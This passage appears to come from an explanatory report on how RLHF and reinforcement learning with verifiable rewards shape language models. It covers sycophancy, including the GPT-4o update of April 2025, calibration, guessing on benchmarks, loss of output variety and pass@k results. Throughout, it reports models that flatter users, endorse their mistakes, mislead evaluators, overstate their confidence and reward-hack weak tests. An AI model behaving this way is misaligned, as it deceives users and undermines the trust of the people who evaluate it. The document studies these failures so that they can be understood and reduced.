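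Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer a mathematical account that can explain such mixed results. For a prompt that contains a user's mistake, a small amount of training changes the chance of endorsing the mistake by approximately

$$\Delta S \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\; p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model endorsed the mistake before training, the two $\bar r$ terms are the average rewards for agreeing with the user and for correcting the user, and $\beta$ is again the penalty weight from the RLHF objective. If $\beta$ is 2 and agreement earns 0.4 more reward, a model that endorses the mistake half the time will do so about 5 percentage points more often after training. A model that endorses it only 2% of the time will change by about 0.4 percentage points, because it produces so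 few agreeing answers to reinforce. If corrections earn more reward, the same training reduces sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models scored agreement higher than correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts in which the user was mistaken. Choosing the highest-scoring of many responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on prompts where the reward models scored correction higher.

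Most sycophancy probably does not begin in preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. One benchmark measures how often a model sides with opinions in a user's description of themselves. The base models did so about 72% of the time and the instruction-tuned versions 80–92%. Preference training added 7.2 points for Tülu 3, 2.2 for Olmo 3 and nothing for SmolLM3. Olmo 3's score rose by another 11.7 points in its final stage, which used checkable answers.

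These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and their developers used direct preference optimisation or a similar method, without a separate reward model, so larger models trained with RLHF may differ. The stages may also not be independent causes, because developers sometimes use existing models to write instruction-tuning responses, and those models may have learned to flatter from their own preference training.

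The preference data itself also contains only a modest bias. Researchers at Meta compared three collections of human choices in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026):

| Source of the choices | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Arena's voters | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
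| Community Alignment, with annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People often favoured agreement where it was appropriate, such as when the user was right. But when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Arena's voters chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 points more often than the less agreeable one. Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. How much sycophancy a model can learn from human judgments therefore depends on who judges the answers and in what setting.

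### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short note published that week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

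Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, programming, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users tried the update in a live comparison and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

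The live comparison could not be an independent check on the new reward, because both relied on what users liked. If users rate flattering answers highly, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test of their satisfaction.

User ratings may also be risky because the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models will favour agreement more in this case, since that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. ChatGPT's ratings and Arena's votes are both collected this way. The Arena result on moral claims is consistent with the conjecture, but the three collections differ in too many other ways to test it.

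By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough to act. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and restored the previous version over the next day or so. It then promised several changes to its release process:

- It would add tests for sycophancy.
- Problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a release, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the live comparison looked good.
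- Some updates would go first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
- It would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. The case is still good evidence that users' approval can mislead a developer, because OpenAI withdrew a popular update within days despite strong commercial reasons to keep it.

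### Sycophancy in newer models

Newer models have not become steadily less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that Gemini's average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. The changes were small, and 3.0 was statistically indistinguishable from 2.0.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models from 2026 in longer conversations, with another model playing a user who repeated requests and pushed back. Grok 4.6 gave in or flattered the user in 26.2% of the 390 sycophancy scenarios, GPT-6 Astra in 27.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. About a third of the failures were severe. Nearly all of them came after the model's first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each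 scenario and preferred one that had already made another model fail.

An instruction to put accuracy first cut the rate to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But with this instruction, Gemini ignored or misrepresented users' feelings in 41.8% of the scenarios designed to test this, up from 5.5%. A longer instruction to be both accurate and warm reduced sycophancy by about half or more in the four models tested, without making them colder. The researchers had tuned this instruction on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

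Information about the user can also make a model more agreeable. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made the problem worse.

Competition for users does not necessarily make models more sycophantic. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a chatbot to consult on decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away. Participants rated a more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time.

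Even the ordinary chatbot favoured the choice the person already leaned towards, offering 63% more arguments for it than against it. Its advice still brought people with opposite inclinations closer together and made their answers to factual tasks more accurate, probably because it also contained useful information. Advice biased towards the user's view can therefore still be better for them than no advice. The study covered single decisions in an experiment, so its results may not apply to someone who seeks reassurance from a chatbot every day.

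### When human feedback made answers more truthful

Human feedback has also reduced false statements. Ouyang and colleagues looked at customers' requests for summaries and other answers that should contain only information from a supplied text. Contractors found invented content in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. InstructGPT also improved on TruthfulQA without being specially instructed to be truthful, although its smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When told to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to do so rather than confidently state a falsehood, and GPT-3 was worse at this.

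These results are compatible with Wen and colleagues' experiment, because a contractor checking a summary against a short text can spot an invented detail and mark it down, but an evaluator with three minutes and a long passage often can't.

The 21% figure counts only the inventions that contractors noticed. If RLHF also made some harder to spot, the true improvement would be smaller. The comparison with GPT-3 also combines instruction tuning with training on preferences, so it does not show how much each contributed.

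### Helping evaluators judge better

Giving evaluators more time may not stop a model from learning to mislead them. In the first of Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, people with no time limit made the judgements used to train the reward model, and the language model still learned to mislead. Those people had judged arguments by humans and GPT-4, so the reward model was not trained on the arguments that the language model later produced during RLHF. Collecting new judgements as the model changes, as Meta did over five rounds for Llama 2-Chat, should help with that problem.

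Reward models that judge truth more accurately could greatly reduce how often false responses are rewarded. Sharma and colleagues told a model to defend common misconceptions, sampled 4,096 responses to each and used a reward model to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model picked a response that supported the falsehood about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have picked one about 25% of the time, because in those cases every sample supported the falsehood.

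Researchers have proposed several ways to use language models as assistants to human judges:

- **Critique:** a model points out possible errors in an answer, such as a quotation that does not appear in the passage.
- **Test generation:** a model writes further tests for a program, including the unusual inputs that Wen and colleagues' evaluators rarely tried.
- **Task decomposition:** a model splits a long judgement into smaller questions that a person can check one at a time.
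- **Debate:** two models argue for opposite answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Success on easier errors is weak evidence that a method will catch subtle ones. One method that uses a model's internal activity had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' RLHF model.

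Developers can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. They have not yet trained a model this way. The method needs a detector that can recognise the false belief and the agreement, even when the agreement is only implied. Training against an unreliable detector could teach a model to agree in ways the detector misses.

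## Which effects of post-training do accuracy scores leave out?

Accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, doesn't measure the model's confidence in each answer or how much its answers vary when people repeat a question. Post-training can change both while accuracy stays the same. For example, RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average exam score, but the model's confidence became a much worse guide to whether an answer was right.

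### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Confidence here can mean the probability the model assigns to its answer or a figure it states in words, and the two can differ.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into groups, called bins, by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

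$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. In this invented example, three models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right:

| Model | Confidence | Correct answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
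| A | 95% on 50 questions, 70% on the other 50 | 48 and 32 | 0.035 | 0.14 |
| B | 95% on all 100 | 80 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| C | 80% on all 100 | 80 | 0 | 0.16 |

Model A's confidence is off by 1 point in one bin and 6 points in the other, an average of 3.5 points, or 0.035. Someone with time to check only 50 answers could check those that A gave with 70% confidence and find 18 of its 20 mistakes. Checking 50 of B's answers would find only about 10 mistakes, because B's confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

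Model C has a perfect ECE but is no more help than B in finding mistakes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out this weakness in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* and add that ECE depends on how the tester chooses the bins. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), does not give C a perfect score. A has the lowest Brier score, which is the best of the three.

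### GPT-4's confidence before and after post-training

OpenAI plotted GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU. It grouped the answer options by the probability GPT-4 gave them and measured how often the options in each group were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 after post-training. These figures include the options GPT-4 did not choose, so they are not comparable with an ECE based only on chosen answers.

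The training objectives suggest why this happens. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation really occurs. The RLHF objective instead favours whichever response earns the most reward, and the model that maximises it has the probabilities

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where, as before, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the penalty weight. Suppose the starting model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and its first choice is right 70% of the time on questions like this. If the first answer earns 0.2 more reward and $\beta$ is 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and its probability becomes 95%. The model still prefers the same answer and is still right 70% of the time. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but it is now overconfident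 by 25 points.

Damage to calibration can be easy to repair. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that an RLHF model looked very miscalibrated, but that raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. At that temperature, probabilities of 99% and 1% become 86% and 14%. The ranking of the answers, including the model's first choice, stays the same. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways this adjustment can't correct.

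Later training may also improve calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes taking a Qwen3-4B model already trained with reinforcement learning and tuning it further in different ways on the same data. Supervised tuning restored good calibration. More reinforcement learning raised accuracy closer to the model's high confidence but did not correct that confidence. This result comes from one small model, so it shows only that the loss of calibration can be reversed.

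Newer models can be better calibrated than older ones despite post-training. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

Most users never see a model's token probabilities and have to rely on what it writes. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports that the confidence GPT-4 stated in words was substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after a temperature adjustment. A high expected calibration error (ECE) computed from token probabilities therefore doesn't prove that a model's stated confidence is equally poorly calibrated.

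### Reward models and confident wording

RLHF can also distort stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The models mostly gave high ratings after preference training but used more of the scale before it.

Researchers made two copies of the same answer, one ending with a confidence rating between 7 and 10 and the other with a rating between 0 and 3. Reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher score, whether the answer was good or bad.

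Because the copies were otherwise identical, only the rating can explain the difference. The test does not show that people prefer confident answers, because ordinary preference data rarely includes such ratings and the reward models had therefore had little training on them. Whatever the cause, a language model trained against these reward models would get a higher reward for stating a confidence of 9 than a confidence of 3.

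Leng and colleagues then trained models with ordinary PPO, which generally raised accuracy but worsened calibration. One of the two remedies they tried was to train the reward model further, so that it preferred high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, this lowered expected calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary PPO.

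The other remedy keeps the reward model and adjusts its scores:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer without its confidence rating, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 if the model claimed 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it claimed 10%. For an answer 1 point below average, the signs reverse.

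Neither remedy needs an answer key, so both are easy to use, but they train the model to be confident when the reward model gives an answer a high score. They would not help with the persuasive wrong answers that Wen and colleagues studied, because a reward model that scored such an answer highly would also reward confidence in it.

### Missing calibration figures

Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration scores. The researchers call this an illustration rather than a complete survey, and developers have released newer models since.

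They argue that every benchmark result should come with a calibration score. This would take little extra work for multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics and programming, because a tester needs only a confidence figure and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer. Calibration is much harder to score for essays and long reports, where researchers have not agreed on how to define confidence or correctness.

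Calibration matters most when someone must decide whether to trust an answer without checking it, such as a drug dose or a legal citation, or when an agent must decide whether to act or ask first. It matters less when a reliable test can check every answer.

### Why guessing raises a benchmark score

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

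"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces false statements by language models partly to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the paper predicts that a base model will invent at least 20% of birthdays, even if the data contains no mistakes. A base model can therefore be well calibrated and still state falsehoods.

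Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this by scoring that reply as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday therefore has a higher expected score if it names a random date, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, than if it admits it doesn't know.

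Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark answers from 1 to 10, but under its marking guide an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. The expected score for answering is then

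$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

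Penalising wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 10 right. With one point per correct answer, the first model scores 60 and the second 70. If each error also loses a point, the first still scores 60 but the second drops to 40.

Some exams for people have deducted marks for wrong answers, including India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Some specialised hallucination tests also penalise errors, though Kalai and colleagues say that most don't state the penalty in their instructions. They want mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt stated penalties, because good results on a specialised test matter little if the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

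This argument proves that guessing maximises the score, but not that benchmark scoring is the main reason models guess. Reward models that favour confident wording would still encourage guessing even if every benchmark changed its rules. A model might also learn to answer "I don't know" only when the prompt mentions a penalty for wrong answers, and chatbot users rarely mention one.

Penalties also work only if the model's confidence reflects its accuracy. With a threshold of 0.75, the overconfident model in the RLHF example would answer because its confidence is 95%. It is right only 70% of the time, so it would lose an average of 0.2 points per question. The low score would reveal the overconfidence, but the model would still need better calibration to correct it.

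Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their marking also treats all errors as equally serious and ignores other ways of expressing doubt, such as asking a question or leaving out an uncertain detail. The right penalty depends on how much harm an error would do, which varies between uses. Publishing a calibration score next to accuracy would avoid choosing a penalty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider the two proposals compatible.

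### How post-training makes answers less varied

The formula that explains overconfidence also predicts less varied output. If a reward model scores one of two equally good metaphors slightly higher, training makes the language model much more likely to use that one.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured how varied a model's outputs are, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained to summarise Reddit posts. They compared a version that had only supervised tuning with one that also had RLHF, collecting 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each version. The RLHF version's summaries of a post were much more alike in wording and meaning. The two versions hardly differed on a third measure, how often summaries of the same post contradicted one another, but most uses don't need that kind of variety.

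Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike after RLHF. This didn't happen when the researchers used the same reward model to choose the best of 16 summaries from the supervised version, so the reward model alone can't explain the increase in similarity.

In return, RLHF produced better answers. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the RLHF model's output to the supervised model's on both Reddit posts and news articles, though neither model had trained on the news articles. Whether RLHF generalised better is less clear, because both models' results fell by similar amounts on the news articles. In a separate experiment on following instructions, RLHF held up much better on unfamiliar requests with several steps, but had little advantage on easier ones.

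Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models. They suspect their measures don't suit long answers, so the evidence for a loss of variety comes mainly from short summaries.

When Kirk and colleagues increased $\beta$, the summaries got worse and less varied, although the simple formula implies that a larger $\beta$ should preserve variety. Training evidently doesn't reach the formula's ideal solution, and increasing the penalty is not a reliable way to preserve variety.

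Supervised tuning can narrow a model's answers too. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares a moderately tuned model with one tuned for too long. On MATH-500, the two had almost the same accuracy with one attempt, 15.2% and 15.8%. But entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was 0.184 for the first model and 0.024 for the second. Allowing several attempts added 15.3 points to the first model's score and only 11.2 to the second's.

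The loss of variety from RLHF may be avoidable. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that a modified method produced more varied answers than ordinary RLHF, and that GPT-4 gave those answers higher scores on MT-Bench. The models had at most 7 billion parameters.

### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models also give similar responses. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses per request from each model. An embedding model turned each response into a list of numbers, which a program used to score how similar two responses were. A score near 1 means the texts are very similar.

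When one model answered the same request several times, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores lack a fair comparison. Responses to unrelated requests score about 0.11, but two answers to the same request would score higher anyway because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In the original data, pairs that answered the same request with clearly different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8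 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

Schaeffer and colleagues found the river metaphor in 90% of the metaphors for time from 43 of the original study's models, and in 81% of those from 15 newer ones. But it is a very old human metaphor, and neither study has a sample of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

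The study is also weak evidence about post-training in particular, because Jiang and colleagues did not look for the cause and list shared pretraining data as one possibility alongside alignment. They did find that reward models agree less with people's ratings when people consider the answers about equally good. In those cases, a small, arbitrary preference could narrow a model's answers without improving them.

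Users can recover some variety by changing the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, and in one version of the prompt told them to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Among the responses the researchers could classify, the share that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not assess the metaphors' quality.

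### When variety matters

Someone who wants a sum checked or a contract summarised needs one good answer, so variety doesn't help. Consistent answers may even be better, because two colleagues who ask the same question should get the same facts.

Variety matters when people want many different outputs from one model, such as twenty plot ideas for a novelist or thousands of different attempts by a safety team to make another model misbehave. It also matters when a program generates many solutions to a problem and keeps the best, because this method is less useful if reinforcement learning has narrowed the range of solutions. Kirk and colleagues suggest that supervised tuning without RLHF may suit such uses better.

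Similar answers can also be a problem for a group even when each member is satisfied. If thirty students ask for a metaphor about time, each may be happy with a comparison to a river, but their teacher will read nearly the same line thirty times. Like accuracy scores, preference votes don't measure this problem, because each voter sees only two answers.

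## Has training on checkable answers made benchmarks the target again?

Training on checkable answers has largely made benchmarks the target again, although the tests developers now compete on resemble work tasks more than exams. Since late 2024, many developers have added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program decides whether an answer earns a reward. The same program can score a benchmark. The method suits tasks that have an answer key or an automatic test, such as mathematics and programming.

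### How RLVR works on one problem

Suppose a teacher buys seven packs of pens, some holding 6 pens and the rest 10, and gets 54 pens in all. How many packs hold 10? The answer is 3. Training on this problem might go as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program finds the final number in each solution and compares it with the answer key. Two solutions end in 3 and get a reward of 1. The other six end in something else and get 0.
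3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in the two correct solutions become more probable and those in the six wrong ones less probable.
5. It moves on to other problems and repeats the process many times.

For the third step, many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It gives solution $i$ the weight

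$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the solution's reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Success on a problem that the model usually fails therefore counts for more than success on an easy one.

If all eight solutions are wrong, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens 92% of the time with a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts. RLVR therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. Bansal and colleagues found that the more often a base model reached a right answer within several attempts, the better it did after reinforcement learning. With some very early copies of their model, training improved the score in some runs but not in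 others.

Training on checkable answers doesn't require anyone to write solutions for the model to copy. The reward depends only on the final answer, not the steps, so a solution that reaches the correct answer through two errors that cancel out gets the full reward, while a sound method with a slip in the last line gets nothing.

Confident wording or invented statistics can raise a reward model's score, but they don't change the result of a program that compares two numbers. RLVR therefore removes one incentive for a model to become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Comparing numbers can't measure the quality of a birthday message, so developers still use learned preferences as well.

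### Tülu 3, o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported that accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time spent on each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. OpenAI did not publish the reward it used, so outsiders can't tell how much of the training relied on automatic checks.

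In a preference test reported in the same announcement, people preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. The new training had improved the model most on tasks whose answers could be checked.

The Allen Institute for AI named RLVR two months later, in its report on Tülu 3 (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). The institute used the method as the last stage of training, after instruction tuning and preference training. The problems came from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and from instructions, such as a word limit, where a program could check whether the model had complied. The institute also tested the model on all three kinds of task, and its scores on them rose by a few points.

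DeepSeek went further in January 2025 by training DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, with no instruction tuning. It rewarded correct answers and putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model at this stage because it had found that large-scale reinforcement learning tends to exploit one.

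R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, since nothing in the reward discouraged either. For DeepSeek-R1, the model meant for users, DeepSeek added supervised examples and a final round of training that included reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, so it used RLHF alongside RLVR.

### When the reward and the benchmark share a checker

Let $c(x, y)$ be 1 if a program accepts answer $y$ to problem $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Apart from any penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLVR tries to maximise

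$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,c(x, y)\,\big]$$

where $D$ is the collection of training problems. If $D$ is a set of test problems instead, the same formula gives the model's expected benchmark score with one attempt per problem. Training and testing then differ only in which problems they use.

A developer who uses RLVR on GSM8K's training problems is directly raising the quantity that GSM8K measures, and none of the earlier objectives matched a benchmark's measure this closely.

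Training on checkable answers is useful when the check captures what a user wants. A sum that is correct in a test is also correct in a household budget. But the reward also teaches the layout that the checker expects, so some of the resulting gain comes from practice with the test. Wang and Heckel removed this kind of advantage with brief training, after which a base model nearly caught up with tuned ones. Bansal and colleagues included a reward for formatting in their reinforcement learning. They could then test the trained models without worked examples, but still gave the base models eight.

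### Does RLVR teach anything new?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started a long debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions trained by RLVR, giving each many attempts at every problem. The trained models did better at pass@1, which allows one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts $k$ grew.

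An invented example shows how the lines can cross. A test has 100 problems, 60 of moderate difficulty and 40 hard ones. The base model solves each moderate problem 30% of the time and each hard one 1% of the time. RLVR raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero. If attempts are independent, the scores are:

| Attempts per problem ($k$) | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4% | 54.0% |
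| 8 | 59.6% | 60.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 60.0% |
| 256 | 96.9% | 60.0% |

The trained model does almost three times as well as the base model when each gets one attempt, but after 256 attempts the base model has found a solution to nearly every hard problem by chance, while the trained model has solved none of them.

RLVR can cause such a loss without penalising a correct answer. Most groups of eight attempts at a hard problem contain no success, so training rarely reinforces the uncommon approach that would solve it. Training on the moderate problems also makes the model's usual approach more likely everywhere, including on hard problems where it fails.

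Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model reliable at what its base version could already do, a form of elicitation that researchers call sharpening. But they found that training on solutions written by a stronger model could add abilities the base model lacked.

One objection is that a large $k$ rewards luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if a model judge also accepted the reasoning. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems even at large $k$. This weakens Yue and colleagues' case in mathematics, but they also saw the crossing in programming, where a lucky guess seldom passes a set of tests.

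Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) argued that earlier training runs had been too short. Its researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it got. But on some mathematics tests, its score at large $k$ stagnated or fell. The largest gains came on tasks where the starting model was weak, which suggests that earlier experiments found little new ability partly because they tested mathematics on models already heavily trained in it.

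In 2026, Bansal and colleagues traced sharpening to the order of training. They took copies of their own 1-billion-parameter model and compared two routes on grade-school mathematics:

| Training route | One attempt (pass@1) | 32 attempts (pass@32) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning, then reinforcement learning | Rises at both stages | Rises sharply with supervised tuning, then slips during reinforcement learning |
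| Reinforcement learning alone | Rises | Rises |

They suggest that a model tuned on worked solutions has already seen how to solve the training questions, so reinforcement learning can only refine those methods, while a model without the solutions has to find its own. Pass@32 fell only slightly, after a much larger rise, so the standard route still left the model well ahead of its base version.

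This explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. Several of the models Yue and colleagues examined had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and their lines crossed too. But many were Qwen2.5 models, whose pretraining probably included question-and-answer text, so they may already have had something like supervised tuning. ProRL's starting model had been tuned on another model's reasoning, and long training still extended what it could do. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and a crossing might appear only beyond that.

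Their other results suggest that the choice of data matters at least as much as the order. Supervised tuning with about 23 solutions per problem beat reinforcement learning at pass@8 and pass@32. For competition problems, adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than quadrupling the model's size did. Averaging supervised and reinforcement learning updates gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, but a lower pass@1.

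For most users, accuracy on a single attempt matters most. Someone who receives 256 answers can't pick out the one right answer without a checker, so a rise from 18% to 54% is a real improvement even if it adds no new ability. The loss matters to people who have a checker and can run many attempts, such as mathematicians searching for a proof that a computer can verify. All these experiments used fairly small open models. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the comparison on GPT-6 Astra, which, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics before its release.

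### How models exploit weak checks

Automatic checks can be incomplete. Software tests try a program on only some inputs, so a wrong program may pass them all. When a model earns the reward without doing what the developers intended, researchers call it reward hacking. Wen and colleagues' programming models, which earned rewards for passing two simple tests, are a mild case.

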